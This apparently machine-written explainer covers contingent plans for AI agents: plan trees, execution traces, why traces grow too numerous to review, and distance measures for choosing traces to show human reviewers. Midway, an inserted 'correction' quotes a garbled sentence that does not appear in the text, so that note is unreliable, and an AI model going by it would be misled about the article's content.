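# Choosing a few execution traces to show people what a contingent plan can do

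## What a contingent plan is and what its reviewer must find out

A contingent plan, also called a conditional or branched plan, branches on what an agent observes while it acts. Such plans belong to automated planning, the field of artificial intelligence in which a program searches for actions that complete a described task. If the agent knows everything that matters in advance, one fixed sequence of actions is enough. A robot that does not know whether rubble blocks its road needs a plan with a step for checking, one course of action for a clear road and another for a blocked one. Researchers have applied contingent planning to lunar rovers, construction robots and customer-service chatbots.

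In many of these settings, a person has to approve the plan before the agent carries it out. One plan contains many possible courses of action, often too many to read, so the reviewer will see only a few. Which ones are worth showing depends on how the plan works and what the reviewer is trying to find out.

### The problem and the tree that solves it

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, define a contingent planning problem by five components:

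- a finite set of propositions, which are facts that may be true or false, such as "there is a rock on the road";
- physical actions, each with a precondition that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards;
- sensing actions, each of which reveals whether certain propositions are true and leaves the world as it was;
- a formula that describes the possible initial states;
- a goal, the set of propositions that must be true at the end.

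The formula represents the agent's uncertainty. It may specify some facts, leave others open, and relate the open ones to each other (for example, if this door is locked, that one is not).

In *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, Brafman and Shani (2014) represent this ignorance as a *belief state*, the set of world states the agent cannot yet rule out. At the start, it contains every state that satisfies the formula. A physical action changes each state in the set. A sensing action removes the states that are inconsistent with the observation.

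Brafman and Shani represent a contingent plan as a tree in which each node is labeled with an action and each edge with an observation. A physical action tells the agent nothing, so its node has a single edge below it. A sensing action has one edge for each possible answer, and its node is a *branch point*. To execute the plan, the agent performs the action at the root, follows the edge that matches what it observed, and repeats this at each node it reaches. Brafman and Shani assume that an action always has the same effect in the same state and that sensors are always correct, so each initial state determines exactly one path. The tree solves the problem if, for every initial state the formula allows, the goal is true at the end of that path. A complete path with its observations is an *execution trace*, or trace for short.

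The same plan can also be written as a *policy*, a rule that gives the agent's action for each situation it may reach. Muise, Belle and McIlraith (2014), in *Computing Contingent Plans via Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning*, treat the two forms as equivalent. The situations are belief states, and following the policy through every possible answer produces the tree. They store the plan as a graph in which branches may join again, which saves a great deal of space. A trace is still a path from the start to an end point.

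### A robot with six possible journeys

Suppose a robot must reach a site and build there (b). It can take a road with two stretches, which it drives with actions d1 and d2, or a detour with three, which it drives with e1, e2 and e3. The robot can clear rubble from the first stretch of road (c1), the second stretch (c2) or the detour (c3), but it cannot move a rock. A cable crosses the detour, and if the cable is live, the robot must cut the site's power (k) before it can pass.

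Five yes/no observations decide what happens:

```
Rock on the road?
├─ no: rubble on the first stretch?
│      ├─ yes: c1, d1, d2, b ................ T2 = c1 d1 d2 b
│      └─ no: d1, then rubble on the second stretch?
│             ├─ no: d2, b .................. T1 = d1 d2 b
│             └─ yes: c2, d2, b ............. T3 = d1 c2 d2 b
└─ yes: e1, then is the cable live?
       ├─ yes: k, e2, e3, b ................. T5 = e1 k e2 e3 b
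       └─ no: e2, then rubble on the detour?
              ├─ no: e3, b .................. T4 = e1 e2 e3 b
              └─ yes: c3, e3, b ............. T6 = e1 e2 c3 e3 b
```

When the robot finds rubble on the first stretch, it clears the whole road, so T2 has no second check. Whenever the cable is live, a fence keeps rubble off the route, so T5 has no check for rubble.

The initial formula records facts like the fence. Five open facts would allow 2⁵ = 32 initial states, but the fence rules out the eight that combine a live cable with rubble on the detour, leaving 24. If the robot finds no rock, 12 remain. If it then finds no rubble on the first stretch, 6 remain, and if it finds none on the second, 3 remain. Those three states differ only in the condition of the detour, which the robot never enters, so T1 works in all of them. By the same count, T3 also covers three states, T2 covers six,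 and T4, T5 and T6 cover four each. These counts are not probabilities, so T2 may be the rarer journey even though it covers twice as many states as T1.

Some planning papers call a trace a *linearisation*, a word with two senses. *Communicating Agent Intentions for Human-Agent Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Porteous, Lindsay and Charles, 2023) uses it for one trace of a branched plan. The older sense applies to partially ordered plans, which fix the order of some steps and leave the rest open. *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning* defines a linearisation of such a plan as a complete ordering of the steps that respects the partial one. For example, if a robot must fetch bricks and fetch mortar before it builds, its plan has two linearisations, and the robot may pick either. All linearisations of a partially ordered plan contain the same actions (Muise, Beck and McIlraith, 2016), so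 a reviewer who has read one has seen every action in the plan. A reviewer who has read one trace of a branched plan may have missed many actions. T1 and T5, for instance, share only b, and the state of the road determines which of them occurs.

### When the actions themselves are uncertain

The robot is uncertain only because it does not know whether the rock is there, and it can find out by looking. In fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, the agent sees the whole state of the world but does not know which effect its actions will have. In *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026), each action has a precondition and a finite set of possible effects, one of which occurs. For example, *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that asks customers where they are going. The customer may name a valid place, abandon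 the trip, or reply with something the bot does not recognise.

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of plan by what they guarantee under such conditions. A *weak* plan has some chance of reaching the goal. A *strong* plan reaches it whichever effects occur. A *strong cyclic* plan works by trial and error. At every point in its execution it can still finish, and if it finishes, it has reached the goal.

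A strong plan reaches the goal within a bounded number of steps, and the standard construction, which Aminof and colleagues also use, makes it plain why. Let L0 be the set of goal states. Let L1 contain L0 together with every state in which some action leads into L0 under all of its possible effects. Build L2 from L1 in the same way, and go on until no new state enters. From a state in L3 the agent can reach the goal in at most three steps, however unlucky it is. (Replace "all of its possible effects" with "at least one", and the construction yields the states from which a weak plan exists.)

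The travel bot has no such bound if it repeats its question after every reply it fails to recognise. That loop is strong cyclic, and its guarantee assumes *fairness*. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) states this assumption as a requirement that an action the agent applies infinitely often in one state must produce each of its effects infinitely often. A customer who never gave a recognisable reply would violate it. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes a strong plan as one that wins against an adversary, and a strong cyclic plan as one that wins against nature. A plan with loops has no longest trace, so a reviewer cannot read all its traces or give a latest time by which the job will be done.

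Sensing fits into this framework with one adjustment. Muise, Belle and McIlraith turn each sensing action into an action with two possible effects, learning that a fact is true and learning that it is false, and give the translated problem to a FOND planner. But sensors are not fair. A robot that looks at the same rock again gets the same result, so a plan that repeated the action until the result changed would never end. Their encoding therefore lets the agent sense a fact only while it does not know it. Since the agent keeps what it learns, no sensing action occurs twice in one execution. If physical actions never fail, a solution therefore has no loops. It is a strong plan with finitely many traces, and the robot's longest, T5 and T6, have five physical actions each. If clearing sometimes fails, T3 becomes an infinite family of traces: d1 c2 d2 b, d1 c2 c2 d2 b, and so on.

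### What the reviewer needs to know

A strong plan always reaches its goal, but it can do harm on the way, so it isn't safe to approve unread. The robot's plan is strong, yet in one of its six traces, T5, the robot cuts the power to the site. Schmalz and Jain treat reaching the goal and staying out of trouble on the way as separate problems. For the second, they list *fail states* that the agent must never enter, and they give a policy a value at every state. The value is 1 at a fail state, and elsewhere it is the highest value among the states that may come next. The policy is safe only from states where the value is 0. If "the site has no power" counts as a fail state, T5 alone gives the plan the value 1 at its root, even though the other five traces are harmless.

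The calculation works only if someone has listed the fail state, though. The reviewer may be the only person who knows that the site's pumps run on that power. I think no planner can supply that knowledge, which is a good reason for a person to review a plan even after a program has proved it correct.

Porteous and colleagues want shipyard staff to be able to judge how much time and risk a plan involves and decide when to take over from the robot. To do that, a reviewer wants to know what the agent will probably do. Their plans attach no likelihoods to sensor readings, so the reviewer can't tell this from the tree alone. Their planner does have an *optimistic plan*, the single course of action it follows while its assumptions about unknown facts hold. If the planner assumes a clear road, the robot's optimistic plan is T1. T1 shows what the robot is set to do, but it doesn't predict what will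 happen. On a hillside where rocks fall every week, the robot will usually take the detour.

The reviewer also needs to know how the plan can depart from that course and which observations trigger each departure. Learning only that the robot may cut the power is alarming and not very useful. If the reviewer also knows that the robot does this only after it finds a rock on the road and then a live cable on the detour, they can send someone to check the cable first.

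A reviewer must also find out when a person should take over. Huang and colleagues describe a case at a simulated lunar outpost. A breaker trips on a power unit, a rover resets it, and it trips again because a module inside has failed. The spare in the inventory is unserviceable. A neighbouring unit has good modules, but it is still energised, and pulling one out permanently ruins its connector, so flight rules require approval from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon. The formal model represents permission as an ordinary proposition in the precondition of the irreversible action. The only sensing action that reveals it is a request to the ground, so the human decision is an observation in the plan.

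Their execution rule lets the rover act on assumptions when it can undo the result, but requires it to verify every precondition before an irreversible step. In 21,000 simulated trials with sound observations, the rover performed no hazardous actions under this rule, but performed one in 7% of those trials under a rule that let it act on assumptions throughout. The robot's plan has no such check before k, and a reviewer who sees T5 can ask for one.

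The lunar work also shows a limit on what a reviewer can learn from any trace. The standard definition assumes that the initial information is correct, actions work, sensing takes no time and the world has no dead ends. Lunar operations violate all four assumptions. If the model doesn't include failed grasps, for example, they won't appear in any trace.

Even the person who wrote the task description may not foresee the resulting plan. IBM researchers built a system, D3WA, in which a designer describes a chatbot by listing its actions, what each one needs and how each may turn out, and a planner composes the conversations. For a bot that helps someone inspect a car, Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues report that 7 actions and 8 variables produce a graph with 63 nodes and 272 edges. The designer can inspect and approve this graph before customers use the bot. But Sreedharan, Chakraborti and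 colleagues (2020), in *D3WA+*, found that designers struggled to understand what their own specifications would produce. They built tools to help designers find out why there is no solution, why an expected conversation is missing from the plan, or why the plan includes a conversation they didn't expect.

Their car-inspection example shows how a reviewer could easily miss a fault. The designer forgets an outcome that lets the user hand the initiative to the bot. After a first repair the planner does find a plan, but the user has to drive every conversation in it. Each conversation may look fine on its own, so the designer can discover that the bot-led conversations are missing only by comparing the plan with what they intended.

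Sreedharan and colleagues respond by shrinking the specification to the smallest version that still shows the fault. In one case, this cut a credit-card bot's specification from roughly two thousand conditions to as few as five. They give little evidence about how designers fare. They found the difficulties in preliminary internal tests, their experiments measured the size of the reduced specifications and the time to compute them, and they left a trial with experienced designers for future work. The method also starts from a known fault, either because the planner found no plan or because the designer noticed that a particular conversation was missing. To notice that, the designer still has to look at some of the conversations in the plan.

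---

*Correction to the text above: in the second paragraph under "What the reviewer needs to know", the sentence beginning "That seems to me-free arithmetic" is garbled. It should read: "No planner can supply that knowledge, which is a good reason for a person to look at a plan that a program has already proved correct."*

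## Listing the possible executions and seeing why they are too many

The robot's plan has six traces, and at 30 seconds each a reviewer can read them all in three minutes. There are only six because no single execution includes all five observations. For example, a robot that finds no rock on the road never checks whether the cable on the detour is live. A plan with no branches has one trace, and each yes/no observation in the tree adds one more, so five observations give six traces.

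The number grows much faster when every path includes every observation. The first observation gives two traces and the second splits each of those in two, so n observations give 2ⁿ traces. Ten observations give 1,024 traces, which take about 8.5 hours to read at the same pace. Twenty give more than a million, which take 364 days of nonstop reading.

Some test problems have far more possible executions. In *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*, Bonet and Geffner tested their planner on an agent that must find coloured balls on a grid and deliver each one to a place that depends on its colour. With 18 balls, 81 cells and four colours, there are (81 × 4)¹⁸ possible initial states, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁵. Several states may share a trace, but the whole plans are still too large, so Bonet and Geffner did not compare their planner with ones that build them. A single execution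 is manageable, averaging 116 actions in the 26 coloured-ball problems, out of 75, that their planner solved.

The count multiplies again when a plan doesn't fix the order of its steps. *Exploiting Relevance to Improve Robustness and Flexibility in Plan Generation and Execution* (Muise, 2014) describes an agent that carries out a partially ordered plan by repeatedly choosing and performing any step whose predecessors it has finished. If m steps can go in any order, the agent can perform them in m! ways, so five steps have 120 orderings and ten have about 3.6 million. If each of 1,024 traces contained five such steps, the reviewer would face 122,880 sequences.

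A retry loop, such as the one the robot needs if clearing can fail, removes the limit, and so does an unknown number of objects. In *Merging Example Plans into Generalized Plans for Non-deterministic Environments*, Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein describe a robot that empties recycling bins and checks whether the object in each is paper or glass. With n bins there are 2ⁿ sequences of readings, and if the number of bins is unknown, no finite tree covers every case.

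### Smaller plans with just as many paths

A tree contains a lot of repetition. T1, T2 and T3 all end with d2 and b, and the robot's tree holds a separate copy of that ending for each. The tree has 26 nodes, counting the sensing actions. If branches share their common endings, 17 nodes are enough for the same six journeys.

Komarnitsky and Shani (2016), in *Computing Contingent Plans Using Online Replanning*, built a planner that finds shared endings while planning. When it has completed the plan below a node, it works backwards from the goal to find which facts the agent must already know there and which it will learn on the way. If the planner later reaches another node where the agent knows the first group of facts, has yet to learn the second, and could draw the same conclusions from the same observations, it links to the finished part instead of planning again. In the robot's case, the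 ending d2 b requires only that the robot knows the second stretch is clear, whether it looked and found nothing there or cleared the rubble itself.

A graph can be far smaller than the full tree. Komarnitsky and Shani compared their graphs with plans from CLG, an earlier planner that writes out the whole tree. All the problems below involve finding a way through a partly unknown place.

| Problem | Nodes in CLG's tree | Nodes in the merged graph |
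|---|---|---|
| ctp-10 | 4,093 | 32 |
| ctp-15 | 131,069 | 47 |
| Doors-9 | 50,961 | 181 |
| Wumpus-10 | 362,615 | 3,971 |

The ctp figures fit a plan with n stages, each with one sensing action and one further action for each answer, followed by a final step. As a tree, this plan has 2ⁿ⁺² − 3 nodes, which is 4,093 for n = 10 and 131,069 for n = 15. If the branches rejoin after every stage, it has 3n + 1 nodes, which is within one node of the reported sizes. If that is the structure, the 32-node graph for ctp-10 contains 1,024 paths, and the 302-node graph for ctp-100 contains about 10³⁰.

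For a plan like that, a reviewer should read the graph. What happens at one stage doesn't affect the next, so about thirty nodes show everything the agent might do. Few plans are this regular. In the Wumpus problem, an agent must cross a grid while avoiding monsters it can detect only by smell. Komarnitsky and Shani suspect that even the smallest possible graph for this problem grows exponentially with the size of the grid. A merged graph also makes it harder to see how the agent reached a given step. For example, a reader who looks at d2 in the robot's graph can't tell whether the robot has cleared any rubble.

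A policy can be smaller still. Muise explains that a rule needs to mention only the facts that matter to it, so one rule can stand for a huge number of complete states. "If the robot is at the second stretch and knows it is clear, drive on" works for T1, T2 and T3. But Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson point out in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that a policy is a set of plans, one for each state from which the agent can reach the goal. To see one of these plans, the reviewer has to pick a starting state and apply the rules step by step.

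### How far a plan will compress

In *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2012) studied when exponentially long plans have much smaller representations. One of their examples, a plan that counts in binary with one action per bit, compresses very well. It begins a1 a2 a1 a3 a1 a2 a1 a4. A *macro* is a name for a sequence of actions or other macros. If M1 = a1, M2 = M1 a2 M1, M3 = M2 a3 M2, and so on, each definition roughly doubles the length, so 30 definitions describe a plan of more than a billion actions.

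Bäckström and Jonsson prove that this doesn't work in general. No method, with macros or without, can compactly represent all the solutions to every planning problem. They also show that some solvable problems have no plan that is both compact and quick to consult at an arbitrary step, under assumptions such as P ≠ NP that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved. Most of these theorems concern single long sequences, so they do not settle how far a branching plan will compress. The two questions are related, though, since one can write a branching plan as a long sequence with the branches as subplans. Bäckström and Jonsson also cite an earlier proof that policies cannot in general be all of compact, efficient and correct.

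Their remarks on explanation matter more to a reviewer than the theorems do. An engineer can do very little with an exponentially long plan, and they think a compact version is useful mainly because it shows the plan's structure. They suggest that a program label each action by its function, look for repeated patterns, and turn them into loops. One of their plans alternates between actions that increment a counter and actions that check part of a logical formula. There are many different actions of each kind, but labeling them by function turns the plan into "increment, check, increment, check", and one loop describes nearly all of it.

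Srivastava and colleagues generate plans that already have this form, using a program that merges example plans into a graph with branches and loops. For a firefighting agent, the program produces a plan to go from floor to floor with a smoke detector and then from room to room with a heat detector, however many floors and rooms there are. A reviewer can understand that plan without seeing any traces.

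Labels can also hide details. Suppose the robot's summary labels every stretch of road or detour "drive", joins consecutive drives, and labels c1, c2 and c3 "clear". T1 and T4 both become "drive, build", T3 and T6 both become "drive, clear, drive, build", and only four patterns remain. The reviewer can no longer see which route the robot takes, which may be acceptable. But if the label "remove obstacle" covers both clearing rubble and cutting the power, T5 and T3 look the same. Bäckström and Jonsson leave open how and when a program can find groups that are useful for explanation.

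### How the shipbuilding planner builds its tree

Porteous and colleagues wanted the complete tree for their construction robot, partly so that staff could see how complicated the plan was. They started from K-Replanner, a program based on Bonet and Geffner's method, which lets an ordinary planner handle sensing. An ordinary planner searches for one sequence of actions and requires the outcome of each action to be known in advance, but the outcome of a sensing action is unknown until it is carried out.

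Bonet and Geffner get around this by first restating the problem in terms of what the agent knows. The agent may know that a fact is true, know that it is false, or not know either way. They then replace each sensing action with two ordinary ones. Both require that the agent is in a position to sense the fact and does not yet know whether it is true. After the first, the agent knows the fact is true, and after the second, it knows the fact is false. The planner can now choose its own sensor readings, so at the second stretch of road, the robot's planner can pick an action that yields "rubble" or one that yields "no rubble". Rubble would mean an extra step, so a planner that prefers short plans picks "no rubble". It does the same for the rock and the first stretch, and arrives at d1 d2 b, the optimistic plan T1.

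During execution, the robot can't choose its sensor readings. K-Replanner follows the optimistic plan until an observation contradicts it, then plans again from what the agent now knows. Facts the agent learns stay known, so its assumptions can be wrong only a limited number of times. Bonet and Geffner prove that the method always reaches the goal for a restricted class of problems, and one of the restrictions rules out moves that leave the agent stranded. They warn that optimism can be a bad policy where the agent can't back up. For example, a robot that drives up a one-way ramp assuming the top is clear may get stuck there if it isn't.

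Each run of K-Replanner deals with one real situation and so produces one trace. To obtain the others, Porteous and colleagues extended it along the lines of Komarnitsky and Shani's method, which branches at every sensing action and plans for each possible reading. For the robot, the work goes like this:

1. The optimistic plan gives T1, which contains three sensing actions (for the rock, the first stretch and the second stretch).
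2. Planning again for rubble on the first stretch gives T2, and for rubble on the second, T3.
3. Planning again for a rock gives a new optimistic course along the detour, T4, with two more sensing actions.
4. Planning again for a live cable gives T5, and for rubble on the detour, T6. Every reading now has a course of action, and the tree is complete.

Each unexpected reading requires one more round of planning and adds one trace, so a tree with 1,024 traces takes 1,024 rounds unless branches merge. Large trees are therefore slow to compute as well as long to read. When Komarnitsky and Shani timed their program, the underlying planner took almost 99% of the running time. The program never needed more than 100 megabytes of memory, but it had not finished the larger Wumpus problems after two hours. The researchers guarantee a complete tree only when actions have predictable effects and the world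 has no dead ends.

### Cutting the list without misleading the reviewer

When the whole tree is too large to build, Porteous and colleagues suggest limiting the number of branch points, though they did not try it. Suppose the limit is one on each path. The robot's tree then splits at the rock and follows the optimistic course on either side, which gives T1 and T4. The reviewer learns that the robot takes the detour if there is a rock, but nothing about the power. The planner has not worked out what the robot would do about a live cable. There might be no way to reach the goal from there, so the truncated plan does not guarantee reaching it, as a strong plan would. The summary should mark each cut with a one-line note giving the observation that leads to it, such as "cable live: not planned", so that the reviewer knows which branch to ask for next.

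For loops, a program can instead unroll each one a fixed number of times and stop. If clearing can fail and the program allows three attempts, then T2, T3 and T6 each become three finished traces and one that breaks off after the third failure. With T1, T4 and T5, that makes 15. A policy picks the action according to the state, so a robot that returns to an earlier state does what it did there before. Any action that can occur can therefore occur on a path that visits no state twice, so leaving out further repeats hides no actions. It does hide effects that build up with repetition and are missing from the model, such as a draining battery or lost time. Each trace that breaks off should end with a note that the robot will keep trying without limit and will finish only if clearing eventually works, which can't happen if its blade has snapped.

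Sampling, by contrast, leaves every branch with some chance of appearing. A merged graph makes this cheap, because a program can count the paths without listing them. It gives each end point a count of 1 and works backwards, adding up the counts wherever the plan branches. In the robot's graph, the check for rubble on the second stretch gets 2 and the check on the first gets 3. On the detour, the rubble check gets 2 and the cable check 3, so the total at the root is 6. To draw a trace with equal chances, the program starts at the root and takes each branch with a probability proportional to its count. (In some merged graphs an early observation rules out a later one, so the program also has to discard paths that no initial state allows.)

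The program could give every trace an equal chance, toss a fair coin at each branch point, or pick one of the 24 initial states at random and follow the plan from there. If someone can estimate how often each reading occurs, the program could use those estimates instead. The last column below assumes that each check for a rock, rubble or a live cable has a 10% chance of finding one.

| Trace | Equal chance per trace | Coin at each branch point | Equal chance per initial state | 10% chance of each problem |
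|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| T2 | 16.7% | 25% | 25% | 9.0% |
| T3 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| T4 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| T5 | 16.7% | 25% | 16.7% | 1.0% |
| T6 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 0.9% |

Because their plans include no likelihoods, Porteous and colleagues assume that every execution is equally likely, as in the first column of percentages. If the last column were correct, that assumption would be badly wrong, since the robot would make journey T1 nearly three times in four. Sampling by probability gives the reviewer a fair picture of an ordinary day, but a small sample will probably miss the power cut. Whatever the method, the summary should state how many traces the plan has, how many the reviewer is seeing, and how the program chose them.

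Drawing an initial state works even when nobody can build the full plan. For example, Bonet and Geffner's planner can solve a coloured-ball problem for one hidden arrangement of the balls at a time, and each run yields a trace. The method also works for agents that have no explicit model, as long as someone can run them. Without the full plan, the total number of traces remains unknown, and the summary has to include this caveat.

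Orderings of independent steps are the easiest thing to leave out, because a program can check all of them together. In Muise's test, every precondition of every step must be supplied by an earlier step or the initial state, and no other step may be able to undo it in between. If the plan passes, every ordering reaches the goal, and the reviewer needs to read only one. But the test covers only preconditions and the goal. If the robot must cut the site's power and also radio the crew about it, and the plan leaves the order open, both orderings pass, even though in one of them the crew loses power without warning. A note that some steps may come in a different order therefore has to name those steps, so that the reviewer can insist that the radio call comes first.

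## Deciding when two traces count as different

A program that shortens a list of traces needs a rule for when two are so alike that a reviewer who has read one can skip the other. The rule usually relies on a *distance*, a number that is zero for traces the program treats as identical and grows as they diverge. Porteous and colleagues use a distance to group a construction robot's traces and show one trace from each group, so the reviewer may never see a difference that the distance leaves out. Alternatively, someone names a few features, such as the route, and the program treats two traces as different if any of those features differ.

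### Counting edits

Porteous and colleagues use Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of changes that turn one sequence into the other. Each change inserts a step, deletes a step or replaces one step with another. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i steps of trace x and the first j steps of trace y. A program fills in a table by these rules, and the last entry is the distance between the whole traces:

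```
D(i, 0) = i          D(0, j) = j

D(i, j) = the smallest of
     D(i−1, j) + 1       (delete step i of x)
     D(i, j−1) + 1       (insert step j of y)
     D(i−1, j−1) + 0 if the two steps match, + 1 if they don't
```

T1 (d1 d2 b) becomes T2 (c1 d1 d2 b) with one insertion. Turning T2 into T3 takes two changes, deleting c1 and inserting c2. Turning T1 into T4 takes three, since the robot's two road drives become detour drives and the detour has one more. The full table for the robot is:

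| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **T2** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **T3** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **T4** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **T5** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **T6** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The road traces (T1, T2, T3) are within distance 2 of each other, as are the detour traces (T4, T5, T6), and every road trace is at least 3 from every detour trace. Most people would probably divide the journeys into the same two groups. But T5 and T6 are both at distance 1 from T4, so cutting the power to the whole site counts as much as clearing some rubble.

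This happens because every mismatch counts as 1, whatever the actions. Porteous and colleagues treat each *ground action* (an action with its particular objects filled in) as a separate word, so moving to one square of the grid differs as much from moving to the next square as from building a wall. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) describes a related fault in existing measures, which generally cannot detect that two plans differ only in swapped resources. If the robot had two identical blades, clearing rubble with one or the other would count as two different traces.

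A program can give some changes more weight than others. If every change that inserts, deletes or replaces k had a weight of 5, T5 would be further from T4 than T1 is. Somebody would still have to know that k matters and choose the weight.

### Comparing actions, states and causal links

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2012), in *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, define three other distances, all of which run from 0 to 1. The simplest compares the sets of actions in two plans. If A(p) is the set of actions in p, then

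δ(p, q) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|

T1 and T2 have four distinct actions between them and share three, so their action-set distance is 0.25. Order and repetition don't affect this distance. Two traces that cut the power and radio the crew in opposite orders are at action-set distance 0, but at edit distance 2. A trace that clears the same rubble ten times is also at action-set distance 0 from one that clears it once. Because the distance is a proportion, an extra step counts for less in a longer trace. Adding the step of cutting the power puts T5 at 0.20 from T4, while adding the step of clearing rubble puts T2 at 0.25 from T1.

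State distance compares the situation after the first step of each plan, then after the second, and so on. For two states, Δ is the same ratio as above, computed on the facts that are true in each. If the longer plan passes through states s1 to sk and the shorter one through r1 to rm, then

δ = (1/k) × [Δ(s1, r1) + … + Δ(sm, rm) + (k − m)]

Each leftover state of the longer plan adds 1. Another version assumes that the agent with the shorter plan stays in its final state, so each leftover state adds only its difference from that state. Nguyen and colleagues note that state distance doesn't depend on how a plan is represented, so it can compare a contingent plan with a policy. It can also show that different actions lead through similar situations. Two plans in their example share no actions, so their action-set distance is 1, but their state distance is 13/18 (about 0.72), or 0.5 in the other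 version.

State distance handles timing poorly. Suppose the robot's state records only its position and whether it has built. In T2, the robot spends its first step clearing rubble and stays one step behind T1 for the rest of the journey, so the distance between T1 and T2 is 0.875. The distance between T1 and T4, where the robot takes an entirely different route, is also 0.875.

The last of the three uses *causal links*. A causal link records that one step makes a fact true and a later step needs it. For example, c2 clears the second stretch so that the robot can drive it with d2. The formula is the same as for action sets, with links in place of actions. Causal links distinguish T2 from T3, which are equally far from T1 by edits and by action sets. In T2, c1 clears the whole road, making two later drives possible, while c2 makes only one possible. But swapping two steps that don't depend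 on each other changes no links, so the order of the power cut and the radio call again makes no difference.

| Pair | What differs | Edits | Action sets | States | Causal links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T2 | clears the whole road first | 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| T1, T3 | clears the second stretch | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| T2, T3 | where it clears | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| T1, T4 | route | 3 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
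| T4, T5 | cuts the power | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| T4, T6 | clears the detour | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

(The last column treats the initial state as a first step and the goal as a last one. It assumes that every action needs the robot to be in the right place, that d1, d2 and e3 also need a clear stretch, and that e2 needs a dead cable.)

Only the state column separates the power cut from the rubble on the detour. It does so because the robot cuts the power earlier in its journey than it clears the rubble, and so runs behind T4 for longer, which is a poor reason to count the two traces as different. Adding "the power is on" to the recorded facts raises the distance between T4 and T5 only from 0.70 to 0.73.

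### What happened when researchers compared the measures

Nguyen and colleagues used a planner to find sets of k plans in which every pair was at least d apart, trying many values of k and d on six delivery problems. The planner succeeded for 237 combinations of k and d with action-set distance, 462 with state distance and 565 with causal-link distance. They then measured each set with the other two distances. Sets spread out by actions were about 1.3 times as far apart by states and about 2 times as far apart by causal links, but sets spread out by states or causal links were, on average, less than half as far apart by actions.

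This is probably because different actions usually produce different states and links, while reordering the same actions can also change both. So if a program can compare plans by only one of the three, action sets are the strictest choice. No people took part, so this is little evidence of whether people would find the plans different. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to offer a user a choice of plans, and assumed that plans with different basic elements are less likely to appeal equally.

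Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, tested whether varied plans lead to varied results. They used Wargus, a strategy game in which a plan specifies where military units move, attack or stand guard. Their general-purpose distance counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. By this measure, attacking with a battering ram is as far from attacking with a catapult as it is from building fortifications. Their domain-specific distance is 0 if the same type of unit attacks in both plans and 1 otherwise.

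Coman and Muñoz-Avila used each distance to generate sets of four plans, then played every plan four times and averaged its scores. Over the five test problems, a set built with the domain-specific distance contained 3.2 different scores on average, compared with 2.3 for the general-purpose distance and 1.1 for a planner that made some of its choices at random. Comparing plans by one yes/no fact about the attacking army therefore produced more varied scores than comparing them by a count of all the actions. The test favoured the domain-specific distance, though, because Coman and Muñoz-Avila had chosen unit type partly for its effect on the score, which drops by different amounts when different units are lost.

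The general-purpose distance also led to plans padded with pointless actions, because each extra action pushed a plan further from the ones before it. For example, driving a truck back and forth can make a plan arbitrarily distant from the others. A finished contingent plan doesn't have this problem, since the planner has stopped before the traces are measured. Still, a trace that happens to contain many trivial steps will look more unusual than it is.

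The general-purpose distance in this work ignores the order of actions, so the results support a measure related to edit distance but do not test edit distance itself. Porteous and colleagues nevertheless cite the work as showing that edit distance finds diverse plans, and describe it as using the same measure.

### The same actions for different reasons

Porteous and colleagues compute edit distance on the actions alone and leave out what the sensors report, because they argue that sensor readings can be irrelevant. This is true in a small plan they draw, where at several branch points the robot checks a square for rubble and then carries out the same building step whatever it finds. Someone watching the robot would see no difference between those traces.

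Including the readings would also distort the distances. If each reading counts as a word, the distance from T1 to T2 rises from 1 to 3. One of the extra edits comes from the second rubble check, which the robot doesn't need in T2, so skipping it would count as much as cutting the power.

But if the distance leaves out the readings, traces with the same actions have distance zero even when the agent acts for different reasons. Suppose the road also has a gate, and the robot takes the detour if the gate is locked or if there is a rock. Both traces can then be e1 e2 e3 b. A program that groups traces by distance will put them together, and the reviewer will see at most one of the two reasons. If the reviewer doesn't see that the gate may be locked, they won't know to send someone to unlock it, which would be easy. A program can keep the same distance and avoid this problem by listing, beside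 each trace, every set of observations that leads to the same actions.

### Naming the features that matter

In *Behaviour Planning*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2024) object to using distances at all. A distance reduces two plans to one number, from which nobody can recover why the plans differ. For example, T1 is at distance 4 from both T5 and T6, but only one of those two involves a power cut. They also think it is hard to capture everything a user cares about in a single function.

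In their method, a person who knows the domain lists the features that matter and the possible values of each, with numerical features divided into bands. The grid of all combinations is the *behaviour space*, and each cell of the grid is a *behaviour*. Every plan falls into exactly one cell. The *behaviour count* of a set of plans is the number of different cells they occupy. For a set S and features f1 to fn,

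BC(S) = |{(f1(p), …, fn(p)) : p in S}|

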